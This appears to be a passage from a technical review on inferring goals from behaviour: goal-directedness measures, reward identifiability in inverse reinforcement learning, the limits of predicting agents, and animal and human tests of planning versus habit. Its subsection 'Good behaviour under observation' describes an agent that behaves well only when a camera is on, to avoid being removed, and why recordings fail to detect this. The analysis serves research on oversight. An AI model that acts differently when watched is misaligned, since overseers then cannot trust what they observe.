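The measure can also give a means a higher score than the end it serves. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system affects an outcome only through some intermediate variable, it scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the outcome, provided that any utility function over each is allowed. A system that presses a button to turn on a lamp will therefore score at least as high for the button as for the lamp.

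### Reactive rules as rival explanations

MEG compares a goal with random guessing, but a reactive rule may explain behaviour better than either. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation directly. An agent pursues some goal in its environment, and a device simply maps inputs to outputs. If $M_g$ is the probability that the agent explanations give to the observed actions, $M_d$ is the probability from the device explanations, and the two kinds start out equally likely, then

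$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

In the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under each agent explanation, the triangle had the goal of reaching one particular balloon and took a best step towards it with probability $1-\epsilon$, where every value of $\epsilon$ was equally likely beforehand. Under the device explanations, each step depended only on the previous step and on what was directly in front of the triangle.

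Suppose, for example, that the triangle takes nine steps, each the only best step towards one of the balloons. Averaging over $\epsilon$ gives this path a probability of $1/10$ for an agent with that goal, or about $1/40$ after allowing for four possible goals. A device must learn its response to each situation separately. If the triangle meets three situations three times each, and always responds to a given situation in the same way, the device explanations give the three responses in each situation a probability of $1/20$. The whole path then has a probability of $1/8{,}000$, which favours an agent by about 200 to 1. If all nine steps occur in the same situation, the device probability is $1/220$ and the odds in favour of an agent are only 5.5 to 1.

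When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds were over 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. Running in circles or turning at every wall strongly favoured a device. A 66-step path to a balloon 36 steps away still favoured an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach by reacting to nearby squares. Random movement had a 92 per cent probability of coming from a device, although neither kind of explanation predicted it well.

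In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. Orseau and colleagues first classified it as a device, but classified it as an agent once they allowed for agents that occasionally change goals. The probability that a system is an agent therefore depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers.

Whether a system is better explained as an agent or as a device, meaning a program that maps inputs to outputs, also depends on which devices the observer considers. If the observer includes every possible program, one of them contains the agent's planner and goal, and so makes the same predictions as the agent explanation. The agent explanation's advantage can then be no greater than the number of bits needed to describe the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, which weakens this effect.

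An agent in this sense may be purely reactive inside. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the network in the Go program AlphaGo that suggests moves without searching ahead. Describing its weights takes a very long list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well. A high probability that a system is an agent is evidence that describing it in terms of goals is useful, but the system could select its actions by any of several mechanisms.

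A third measure, coherence, compares how likely a policy is to be drawn by two random methods, without testing any particular goal. The first method is to pick a random reward function and then a policy that is optimal for it. The second is to pick directly from all the policies. A policy's coherence is its probability under the first method divided by its probability under the second.

Suppose a mouse lives in two connected rooms and at each step either stays or changes rooms. Its four possible policies are to settle in the left room, settle in the right room, keep changing rooms, or stay wherever it starts. Picking a policy uniformly at random gives each a probability of $1/4$. Then suppose each of the four possible moves has a random reward between $-1$ and 1, and future rewards are worth almost as much as immediate ones. Settling in the left room is optimal with probability $17/48$, as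 is settling in the right, and to keep changing rooms is optimal with probability $7/24$. Dividing these probabilities by $1/4$ gives coherences of about 1.4, 1.4 and 1.2. The coherence of staying wherever it starts is close to 0, because this is optimal only if the two rooms are almost equally rewarding.

Tests in small random environments with ten states and four actions showed a similar pattern. Policies that were optimal for some reward function tended to have fewer states in which the agent stayed put forever, and this was the best single clue for distinguishing them from random policies. They were harder to distinguish in environments where the results of actions were random and had little structure. The simplest version of the measure also requires perfect optimality, so a single slip causes the same problem for it as for Ng and Russell's condition.

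### What a goal-directedness score measures

These scores depend on the observer's choices, so Rajcic and Søgaard deny that they are objective. In their view, a score shows only how well a system fits a formal model. In one of their examples, a mouse wanders through a grid with no cheese in it. Every path is equally good for getting cheese, so searching for it looks the same as wandering at random. MEG is 0, but that is also the highest score any mouse could get there.

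Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how precisely a goal should be specified. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or not to be hungry? Would it still want the cheese if it could only eat it tomorrow? Adding another mouse makes the problem harder. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other may have to decide whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the first may be anticipating that decision. The basic models behind MEG describe a single agent in an environment that doesn't reason about the agent. Models with several agents exist, but the calculations quickly become impractical.

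Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the difficulty remains even when we can look inside the system, because different mechanisms can pursue the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is a rather unfavourable test, since networks with very different weights can behave identically, just as the rescaled thermostat behaves like the original. The result casts doubt on reading a goal directly from weights, but it is weak evidence about whether one could find the goal by studying what the network computes.

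The main reply to Rajcic and Søgaard is that MacDermott and colleagues set out to measure predictive fit. On Dennett's view, attributing a goal to a system means claiming that this description predicts its behaviour, which can be true even if nothing inside the system is a separate goal. MacDermott and colleagues also accept that the score depends on the chosen variables. Any policy that doesn't act randomly can get the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. They describe a low score as a lack of evidence, which need not mean a lack of goals, as in the case of the mouse without cheese.

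A score can depend on the observer's choices without being arbitrary. Once two observers agree on the environment, the actions and the outcomes of interest, they should calculate the same score. If they disagree about whether the mouse wants any cheese or only cheddar, they can test this by offering it brie. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools if people state the assumptions behind them. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to call the result a measurement of goal-directedness.

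However, the reply limits what a high score can establish. MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour only in situations where the observer has watched the system. In Langosco and colleagues' training mazes, for example, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner get exactly the same score as goals for the mouse. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal might be one that still predicts behaviour after someone changes the environment, but they leave extending their measure to such changes for future work.

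## What observed behaviour leaves undetermined

Some uncertainty about a system's goal comes from having too little data, but some would remain however long an observer watched. An observer who knows what a mouse does in every square of a maze may still be unable to determine its reward function. If the observer also doesn't know how well the mouse plans, the mouse's behaviour fits any reward function. Even an observer who knows exactly what the mouse wants may be unable to predict what it will do when the maze changes, because they may not know what it believes.

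### Different rewards with the same best policy

The mouse from the earlier example has two connected rooms, and at each step it either stays where it is or changes rooms. It earns a reward of 1 for each step that ends in the right-hand room and 0 for any other step, and the discount $\gamma$ is 0.9. The best policy is to go to the right-hand room and stay there.

Many other reward functions have the same best policy. One can construct some of them by potential shaping, a method that Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999. It gives each state $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and changes the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$ to

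$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With a potential of 0 for the left-hand room and $-10$ for the right-hand room, the rewards become:

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the left | 0 | 0 |
| Move from left to right | 1 | $1 - 9 - 0 = -8$ |
| Stay on the right | 1 | $1 - 9 + 10 = 2$ |
| Move from right to left | 0 | $0 + 0 + 10 = 10$ |

The mouse now loses 8 by entering the right-hand room and gains 10 by leaving it, yet its best policy is still to go there and stay. Staying on the right forever is worth $2/(1-0.9) = 20$. Leaving is worth 10 at once plus 0.9 times the value of being on the left, which is $-8 + 0.9 \times 20 = 10$, for a total of 19. Under the original reward the two values were 10 and 9, so the difference was also 1, and only the difference affects the choice. Any potential preserves this difference because, over a whole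 run, the term for arriving in a state cancels the term for leaving it. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and it is the same for every plan.

A mouse that makes random mistakes reveals more, but not enough. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that receive a small bonus for randomness, weighted by $\lambda$, and therefore choose in much the same way as noisy-rational ones. They prove that for any policy $\pi$ that gives every action some probability, and any function $v$ that assigns values to states, exactly one reward function fits both:

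$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Here $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of arriving in $s'$. The policy does not constrain $v$, so each choice of $v$ gives a different reward function. With two rooms and two actions, the reward function has four numbers. The policy supplies only one number per room, the probability of staying, which leaves two free. An observer can work out how much better one action is than another in the same room, but not how much of that advantage comes immediately and how much comes later.

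This doesn't matter if the observer only wants to predict the same mouse in the same rooms, but it does if the discount changes. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a mouse with the original reward still settles on the right. Under the shaped reward, staying there is now worth only 4, so the mouse takes the 10 for leaving and doesn't come back. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves a general result of this kind. Unless the observed agent discounts the next step by exactly $\gamma$, every reward function has an alternative that produces the same behaviour in that agent but different optimal policies in an agent that discounts by $\gamma$ at every step.

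### What each kind of data can identify

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward function leave each kind of data unchanged. Besides potential shaping, one important change redistributes reward among the possible results of an action without changing the average. Suppose a mouse has one attempt at a flap that opens 70 per cent of the time. The average reward is 0.7 whether the mouse receives 1 for getting through and nothing for bouncing off, or nothing for getting through and about 2.33 for bouncing off. In either case, the mouse prefers the flap to a crumb worth 0.5.

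If someone then oils the flap so that it opens 90 per cent of the time, the first reward makes it worth 0.9 and the second only 0.23, so a mouse with the second reward now takes the crumb. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the effects of actions differ between the old environment and the new one, a reward function that fits the old data perfectly can assign any average reward at all. This holds only if the reward can depend on the outcome of an action as well as on the state and the action.

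Their main results for unlimited data in one environment are as follows:

| What the observer knows | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| The exact value of every action in every state | How each action's reward is divided among its possible results |
| The policy of a noisy-rational agent | The same division, and potential shaping |
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
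| The runs of an optimal agent | The same, and nearly all of the reward in states the agent never visits |
| A noisy judge's choices between pairs of short pieces of behaviour | Only the reward for steps that can't happen |

Noise can make data more informative. If a perfectly rational mouse always turns right, we learn only that right is better. If a noisy-rational mouse with $\beta$ known to be 2 turns right 88 per cent of the time, we can infer that right is better by 1. Similarly, a judge who sometimes chooses the worse of two pieces of behaviour reveals how close they are in value, which a perfect judge never does. Skalse and colleagues caution that this works only if the noise has exactly the assumed form, and real demonstrators are rarely perfectly rational or noisy in just this way.

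### Several environments and discount rates

Since the difficulty is to separate immediate rewards from later ones, it helps to watch the same reward function at work under different conditions. Cao and colleagues prove that two policies can determine the reward function up to an added constant, if the two agents share it but have different discounts or live in environments where actions have different effects. The two situations must be different enough. Technically, the equation

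$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde T(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')$$

must have no solution, across all states and actions, in which both $w$ and $\tilde w$ vary from state to state. The symbols with a tilde belong to the second agent. The two rooms meet this condition whenever the discounts differ, so watching one mouse with a discount of 0.9 and another with 0.5 would be enough. If the discounts were 0.9 and 0.89, however, small errors in the estimated policies could cause large errors in the reward.

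Cao and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action. Without that assumption, changing the maze is not enough to identify the reward, because potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment with the same discount.

The observed states must also include some in which the candidate criteria favour different actions. In Langosco and colleagues' training mazes, the walls vary but the cheese is always in the same corner, so we cannot tell from an agent's behaviour there whether it seeks the cheese or the corner.

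*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the observer in Cao and colleagues' setting doesn't choose the environments. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the observer design them. The paper distinguishes two reasons why a reward function may be unidentifiable. One is representational, because an observer can't detect the scale or zero point of rewards, just as with utilities. The other is experimental, because the environments tried so far don't distinguish between rewards that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

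An observer with complete control over the effects of actions can remove the experimental kind of ambiguity with surprisingly few environments. Suppose a mouse is in a maze of 16 squares, each with its own reward. The observer first groups the squares into eight pairs and lets the mouse either stay where it is or switch to the other square in the pair. The mouse's choices show which square in each pair has the higher reward. Pairing the winners three more times identifies the square with the highest reward, and another four experiments identify the one with the lowest.

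The observer then offers the mouse a choice in each remaining square between staying there forever and taking a gamble that sends it forever to the worst square with probability $\alpha$ or to the best with probability $1-\alpha$. If the mouse switches from gambling to staying when $\alpha$ reaches 0.4, the square's reward is 0.6 on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The observer can test all the squares at once and halve the range of possible values each time, so seven more experiments determine every reward to within 0.01, for a total of 15. In general, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required.

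Nobody has this much control over a real mouse's environment, or over most of the situations an AI system encounters. Amin and Singh therefore also consider an observer who can only build walls, and who chooses each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. Neither observer can rule out a reward function that is 0 everywhere, and both assume that the mouse always makes the best choice.

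### Rewards and planners

Without such an assumption, the problem is much harder. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the term "planner" for the process that turns a reward function into a policy. A planner can be perfect, biased or hopeless. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

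Any reward function then fits any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate explanations that are always available:

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| 1 for whatever action the agent in fact takes, 0 for any other | Rational but short-sighted: takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
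| $-1$ for whatever action the agent in fact takes, 0 for any other | Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| 0 for everything | Indifferent: takes the observed actions whatever the reward |

A mouse that walks to the top-right corner may want to make exactly those turns, may hate making them but always do what it hates, or may want nothing and walk there regardless. More generally, if we negate the reward and reverse the planner in any explanation, the predicted behaviour stays the same. For example, a mouse that wants cheese and plans well behaves just like one that wants to avoid cheese and plans as badly as possible.

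Watching the mouse in more mazes doesn't help, because each degenerate explanation can match whatever the mouse does in all of them. Choosing the wrong explanation could also do harm. Suppose an assistant tries to help someone but knows nothing about their planner. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever policy the assistant adopts, it can't rule out a reward function under which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible amount.

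Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the degenerate ones, because no explanation can be much simpler than they are. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and reward function. Suppose the simplest pair that fits a policy takes 5,000 bits. A slightly longer program can run this planner on this reward function to obtain the policy, then output the indifferent planner for that policy and a reward of 0. If the extra instructions take 50 bits, the indifferent explanation needs at most 5,050 bits. The same argument applies to the other two degenerate explanations.

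A reasonable explanation may be far longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this for people, whose reward function and planner together must account for many specific biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect appeared stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include how strong this effect is in each case and which choices count as mistakes. People disagree about what counts as a mistake, both between and within cultures, and sometimes change their own minds.

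The case against simplicity depends on this part of the argument, which is a conjecture. If a reasonable explanation took 6,000 bits, a prior that halves with each extra bit would overwhelmingly favour degenerate explanations. But if an agent plans almost perfectly for a simple goal, the reasonable explanation may be the 5,000-bit one, and the same prior would favour it by up to $2^{50}$ to 1. Simplicity might therefore work better for a well-trained maze solver than for a person, though nobody has shown this.

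Preferring simpler explanations helps less against the negated explanation, which is longer by only a couple of minus signs. Even which version is shorter depends on the programming language, since an engineer used to minimising functions rather than maximising them would find the negated version more natural. The choice between the two makes a practical difference only when someone treats the function as what the mouse wants and tries to give the mouse more of it.

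Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions they can't learn from observation alone, about what agents are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People must share some of these normative assumptions, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. The noisy-rational model with a positive $\beta$ is one such assumption. It excludes the anti-rational mouse, but it gives wrong answers if the agent's errors are systematic.

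An observer can also study the planner separately, by watching the agent in tasks where its goal is known. If a hungry mouse often misses food behind it, the observer can allow for this when inferring the mouse's goal in other tasks. This assumes the observer is right about the hungry mouse's goal and the mouse plans the same way elsewhere.

### A known goal and unknown beliefs

An agent's behaviour in a new environment may be impossible to predict even if we know its goal and it always chooses what its world model predicts will be best. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) illustrates this with an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and tries to maximise recovery. The patients' blood pressure, which is at level 0 or 1, also affects recovery. The system is grounded, meaning that it correctly predicts what each treatment does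 in the environment where it learned.

Someone then proposes using the system for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that lead to different predictions about which treatment the system will prefer. Both contain five equally common kinds of patient, which the observer can't tell apart. Each cell below shows whether the patient recovers on treatment 0, followed by whether they recover on treatment 1.

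| Kind of patient | Usual blood pressure | Without the drug, both models | With the drug, model A | With the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | No, yes | No, yes | No, yes |
| 2 | Level 0 | No, yes | No, no | Yes, no |
| 3 | Level 0 | Yes, no | No, yes | Yes, no |
| 4 | Level 1 | Yes, yes | Yes, yes | Yes, yes |
| 5 | Level 0 | No, no | No, yes | Yes, no |
| Share who recover | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

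Models A and B give the same predictions for everything observed so far, and for patients 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already at level 1. Their predictions differ for the other three patients because nobody has seen how those patients respond at level 1. With the drug, a system that has learned model A rates treatment 1 at 0.8 and treatment 0 at 0.2. A system that has learned model B rates treatment 1 at 0.4 and treatment 0 at 0.8, so it prefers treatment 0.

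Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out an action. In the simplest case, where the system learns nothing about the patient before choosing, let $z$ be the value that someone fixes and $Y = 1$ a good outcome. The observer can be sure that the system won't take action $d^*$ if and only if some other action $d$ satisfies

$$P_d(Y=1,\,z) > P_{d^*}(Y=1,\,z) + 1 - P_{d^*}(z)$$

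Here $P_d$ is the probability under action $d$ in the original environment. The left side is the worst case for $d$, in which everyone whose blood pressure had to change does badly, and the right side is the best case for $d^*$, in which they all do well. In the example, ruling out treatment 0 would require $0.4 > 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8$, and ruling out treatment 1 would require $0.2 > 0.4 + 0.6 = 1$.

The condition can hold if the fixed value was already common. Suppose 90 per cent of patients had blood pressure at level 1, and 80 per cent of these recovered on treatment 1 but only 30 per cent on treatment 0. The worst case for treatment 1 is then 0.72, and the best case for treatment 0 is $0.27 + 0.1 = 0.37$, so the system will not choose treatment 0. With the same recovery rates, the observer could draw this conclusion only if more than two thirds of patients were at level 1. If the treatments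 don't affect blood pressure and half the patients or fewer were at level 1, no recovery rates would justify it.

Knowing that the system is grounded in several environments can narrow the range. For example, if a new environment fixes both blood pressure and diet, it helps to have seen the system where only one was fixed. The observer can take the highest worst case for one action and the lowest best case for the other, even if they come from different environments. Knowing more about the causes of recovery can also help. But if the system learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, not how, no amount of data from the original environment rules out any action.

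This is consistent with Richens and Everitt's theorem, in which the observer has a policy for each of a large class of changes. Here the observer has to predict the response to a change from behaviour observed without that change.

Some beliefs can't be inferred from behaviour even in the environment where the system was observed. An example is whether the system believes that its patients would have done equally well if they had belonged to a different social group. If 60 per cent of them recover, the system could believe that anything from none to all of them would have recovered in the other group. Bellot and colleagues prove that observing its behaviour can't narrow this range at all.

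They also consider a system that has learned to pursue a proxy for recovery. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to recovery, they can infer nothing about the system's choices in the new environment. If the observer instead knows that the proxy is satisfied for at least 90 per cent of patients who recover, the system's advantage for treatment 1 over treatment 0 can be as low as $-0.64$, compared with $-0.4$ previously. Uncertainty about the goal therefore adds to uncertainty about beliefs, and an observer of a trained network is usually uncertain about both.

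### Good behaviour under observation

An agent may also behave differently when it is observed. If a light in the maze shows whether a camera is on, one kind of mouse might always go to the cheese, while another goes to the cheese when the light is on and to the corner when it is off. The light is on in every recorded run, so each recorded run is equally probable for both kinds. An observer who starts out thinking a mouse is 20 times as likely to be the first kind as the second should therefore still give odds of 20 to 1 after 10,000 recorded runs.

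The second mouse could have an ordinary criterion. It might always want to reach the corner, but go to the cheese when on camera because it believes that anyone who sees it in the corner will take it out of the maze. Its behaviour on camera would then depend on its belief about the observer as well as on its goal.

Results by Skalse and colleagues on unvisited states show how little the recordings can constrain the reward. Suppose a door leads from the maze to a room with no camera, and the mouse never goes through it. The room could still hold a large reward, because a large enough penalty for going through the door would produce the same recorded behaviour.

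The mouse's mistakes could provide evidence. If the second mouse mistook a lit light for an unlit one in 1 per cent of runs, its chance of going to the cheese in all 300 recorded runs would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 per cent. A perfect record would then favour the first mouse by about 20 to 1. A hidden camera would work for the same reason, provided the mouse believed nobody was watching. But if the mouse can always tell when it is being recorded, the recordings contain only behaviour the two mice share.

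## Behavioural tests for planning and habit

An agent's behaviour fits any goal if we know nothing about how it plans. Psychologists get around this by studying agents whose goals are fairly obvious. A hungry rat wants food and a paid volunteer presumably wants money, so their choices can show how they select actions. Psychologists call action selection goal-directed or model-based when the agent chooses by predicted outcomes, and habitual or model-free when it repeats whatever brought rewards in the past. Both produce the same behaviour until something changes, so the experiments have to change something that affects the two differently.

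### Making the food unattractive

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another for free. The foods were sugar pellets and grain pellets, according to Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*. The experimenters then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods, until the rats refused it. For the experimental group this was the food they had earned by pressing, and for the control group it was the free food. The rats then got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

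The most important detail is that the lever delivered no pellets during the test. If it had, a rat that acted purely from habit would have pressed, received something disgusting and gradually learned to press less. Without pellets, it could not learn this. Its stored value for pressing dated from when the food was good, so it should have pressed as much as the control rats. A rat that predicted the pellet, and knew that it no longer wanted pellets, should have pressed less from the start.

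The experimental group pressed less, whether the rats had received the two foods on separate days or alternately in each session. Illness alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill. Later tests in which the rats could earn food again confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong. Perez and Dickinson cite similar results in monkeys and people.

### When pressing becomes a habit

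After long training, devaluing the food may no longer reduce a rat's pressing. In 1985 Dickinson argued that this happens because a well-practised rat presses at a steady rate, so it no longer experiences how its food supply varies with its pressing. He argued that the amount of training is not itself the cause. Short training can have the same effect if the food supply barely depends on the rate of pressing.

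The main evidence comes from comparing two reward schedules. On a ratio schedule, every press has the same chance of producing food. If the chance is 1 in 20, a rat that goes from 20 presses a minute to 40 doubles its food from one pellet a minute to two. On an interval schedule, food becomes available after some time has passed, and the next press collects it. Perez and Dickinson give a common formula for the resulting rate of food,

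$$Y = \frac{B}{tB + a}$$

where $B$ is the number of presses per minute, $t$ is the average interval and $a$ is a constant that depends on the experiment. With $t$ and $a$ both equal to 1, going from 20 presses a minute to 40 raises the food supply from 0.95 pellets a minute to 0.98.

Early attempts to show an effect of devaluation in rats used interval schedules and failed. Adams and Dickinson found an effect using a ratio schedule. In 1983, Dickinson and other colleagues compared the two schedules, matching the rats so that a press was equally likely to produce food on either one. Devaluation reduced pressing only in the rats trained on the ratio schedule. The result was the same when they instead matched the amount of food per minute.

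Having a choice also seems to prevent habits. Perez and Dickinson describe an experiment in which rats learned to press two levers for different foods, both on interval schedules. Devaluing one food reduced pressing of its lever, even when that was the only lever in the test. Devaluation did not reduce pressing in rats trained with a single lever on the same schedule. This fits Dickinson's explanation, since a rat that moves between two levers keeps experiencing what happens when it doesn't press one of them.

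So the same rat might press one lever for its outcome and another from habit. Finding that an agent plans in one task therefore doesn't show that it plans in general.

### Belief, desire and free food

Dickinson and Bernard Balleine proposed in 1994 that an action is goal-directed if it depends on both a belief that the action causes an outcome and a desire for that outcome. Solway and Botvinick similarly hold in *Goal-Directed Decision Making as Probabilistic Inference* (2012) that goal-directed choice requires two kinds of knowledge, which correspond to a world model and a selection criterion.

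Devaluation tests whether an action depends on the desire for its outcome. *Actions and Habits* (2018), a chapter on the psychology of the two systems, adds that an action meets the belief criterion only if the effect of devaluation depends on the causal link between action and outcome. Adams and Dickinson's control group tested for this dependence. All the rats had eaten both foods during training, but only one food had depended on pressing, and only an aversion to that food reduced pressing.

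Contingency degradation tests the belief more directly by weakening the link while the food stays attractive. The strength of the link is the difference between two probabilities,

$$\Delta P = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{action}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no action})$$

In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, a study of decision-making in rats, the first press in any second had a 1 in 20 chance of producing a pellet. The experimenters then gave free pellets with the same probability in every second without a press. This reduced $\Delta P$, the difference a press made to the probability of a pellet, from 0.05 to 0. Over a 20-minute session, a rat could expect about 60 pellets whether it pressed in every second or never. In comparison sessions, the free pellets were of a different kind, so the rat still had to press to get the original ones. A rat that tracks what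 its presses cause should reduce its pressing more when the free pellets are the same kind as the ones it presses for. Solway and Botvinick cite several experiments in which animals responded less once food no longer depended on their actions.

The two tests can give different results. *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* cites a 1998 experiment in which damage to the insular cortex made rats insensitive to devaluation but left them sensitive to contingency degradation. Either test alone would have given the wrong impression of the damage's effect.

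Failing a test is weaker evidence of habit than passing one is of planning. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for a devalued food may be acting from habit, or it may have forgotten which food the lever produced.

### Changing the outcome or the link without new practice

Experimenters generally teach an agent an action, change either the value of the outcome or the link between the action and the outcome, then test the agent without letting it practise under the new conditions. If its choices change at once, it must have combined the new information with something it already knew. Contingency degradation often departs from this method because the animals keep pressing while the free food arrives, so a habit learner that also stored a value for not pressing could gradually learn that pressing was a waste of effort.

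Some much older maze experiments come closer to the ideal. Solway and Botvinick describe one from 1929 in which rats explored a maze for several sessions without food. Once they found food in the exit box, they immediately entered fewer blind alleys, so they had evidently learned the layout before they had any reason to use it. In a 1930 experiment, rats could take a short, a medium or a long path to food. When a barrier blocked only the short path, they tended to switch to the medium one. When the barrier was on a stretch that the short and medium paths shared, they went straight to the long one. A rat that had just learned to try its second-favourite path would have taken the medium path both times.

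Changing the worth and changing the link can also distinguish planning from a method that lies between planning and habit. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a 2026 review, describe the successor representation. For each action, the agent stores how often it expects to visit each future state, and multiplies these numbers by the states' current rewards:

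$$V(a) = \sum_{s} M(a,s)\,R(s)$$

Suppose a mouse has stored the discounted number of future visits it expects to make to each food, which is 0.9 visits to cheese after a left turn and 0.8 visits to nuts after a right turn. If cheese is worth 1 and nuts 0.5, turning left has a value of 0.9 and turning right 0.4. If the cheese then makes the mouse ill, its worth falls to 0 and the mouse immediately turns right, without simulating any steps. But if someone blocks the left corridor while the cheese is still good, the stored 0.9 is out of date and the mouse keeps turning left until it relearns. Passing a devaluation test therefore shows that an agent stores its predictions separately from the worth of the outcomes. To show that the agent can work out a new route, an experimenter must also change which outcomes its actions lead to.

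An immediate change in behaviour doesn't show when the agent did its planning. Kuperwajs and colleagues cite evidence that people also simulate outcomes when they receive a reward and while they rest. These simulations could update stored values before the next choice, which would then look as if it had been planned on the spot.

The maze network trained by Langosco and colleagues has an advantage over a rat in such tests, because an experimenter can stop it from learning by keeping its parameters fixed. Blocking a path is easy, but an experimenter cannot devalue the cheese by feeding the network something. Devaluation would require changing the network itself or training it to accept information about the cheese's value.

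### The two-step task

A devaluation experiment usually changes an outcome's worth once. *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes a task that changes it continually, so that each person provides many small tests. Seventeen people each made up to 201 pairs of choices. The first choice was between two options, A and B, and led to either a blue or a green screen (these labels are illustrative). A led to the blue screen 70 per cent of the time and to the green screen otherwise, while B had the opposite probabilities. Each screen offered two further options, each with its own chance of paying money. These chances drifted slowly, but the 70 and 30 per cent probabilities stayed fixed.

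The informative trials are those in which the first choice leads to the unusual screen. Suppose someone chooses A, lands on the green screen and wins money. A habit learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because A came before the reward. A planner reasons that something on the green screen is worth having and that B is the better way to get there. If the win raises the planner's estimate for green from 0.5 to 0.6 and blue stays at 0.5, then

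$$\text{A: } 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.53 \qquad \text{B: } 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.57$$

The same reasoning gives a prediction for each kind of trial:

| What happened last time | Habit learner's first choice | Planner's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, reward | More likely to repeat | More likely to repeat |
| Unusual screen, reward | More likely to repeat | Less likely to repeat |
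| Usual screen, no reward | Less likely to repeat | Less likely to repeat |
| Unusual screen, no reward | Less likely to repeat | More likely to repeat |

People relied partly on habit and partly on planning. They tended to repeat a first choice that had led to a reward, as expected from habit, but this tendency also depended on whether the choice had led to its usual screen, as expected from planning. The estimated effect of reward was clearly positive in 14 of the 17 people. The effect expected from planning was positive in 10, of whom 7 also showed the effect of reward.

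Daw and colleagues then fitted a model that gives each option a weighted average of a planner's value and a habit learner's value:

$$Q(a) = w\,Q_{\text{plan}}(a) + (1-w)\,Q_{\text{habit}}(a)$$

The median weight was 39 per cent on planning and 61 per cent on habit. The model blends the planning and habit values in every choice, so this weight doesn't imply that people planned on 39 per cent of trials. However, someone who switched between pure planning and pure habit could also get an intermediate weight.

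Brain scans gave similar results. A signal in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, is related to the difference between expected and actual reward, and researchers had attributed it to the habit system alone. Daw and colleagues found that the signal reflected both kinds of value, and that it reflected planning more in people whose choices also reflected more planning. They took this as evidence against a completely separate habit learner.

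The weights may reflect the task as much as the people. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) used simulations to show that planning doesn't improve performance in the original task. Each option's chance of paying out stayed between 25 and 75 per cent. Even if the best option on one screen paid 75 per cent of the time and nothing on the other screen paid more than 25 per cent, the right first choice would win 60 per cent of the time and the wrong one 40 per cent. The gap was usually smaller, so people who could plan had little reason to do so.

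### Habits that look like plans

The planner's pattern can appear without planning. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) used simulations to show that under some conditions a model-free strategy can produce choices that look model-based. For example, a person might learn to choose A when the blue screen has recently given rewards and B when the green one has. After choosing A and winning on the green screen, this person switches to B, just as a planner would. But they could have learned these rules from past rewards alone, without knowing where A and B lead.

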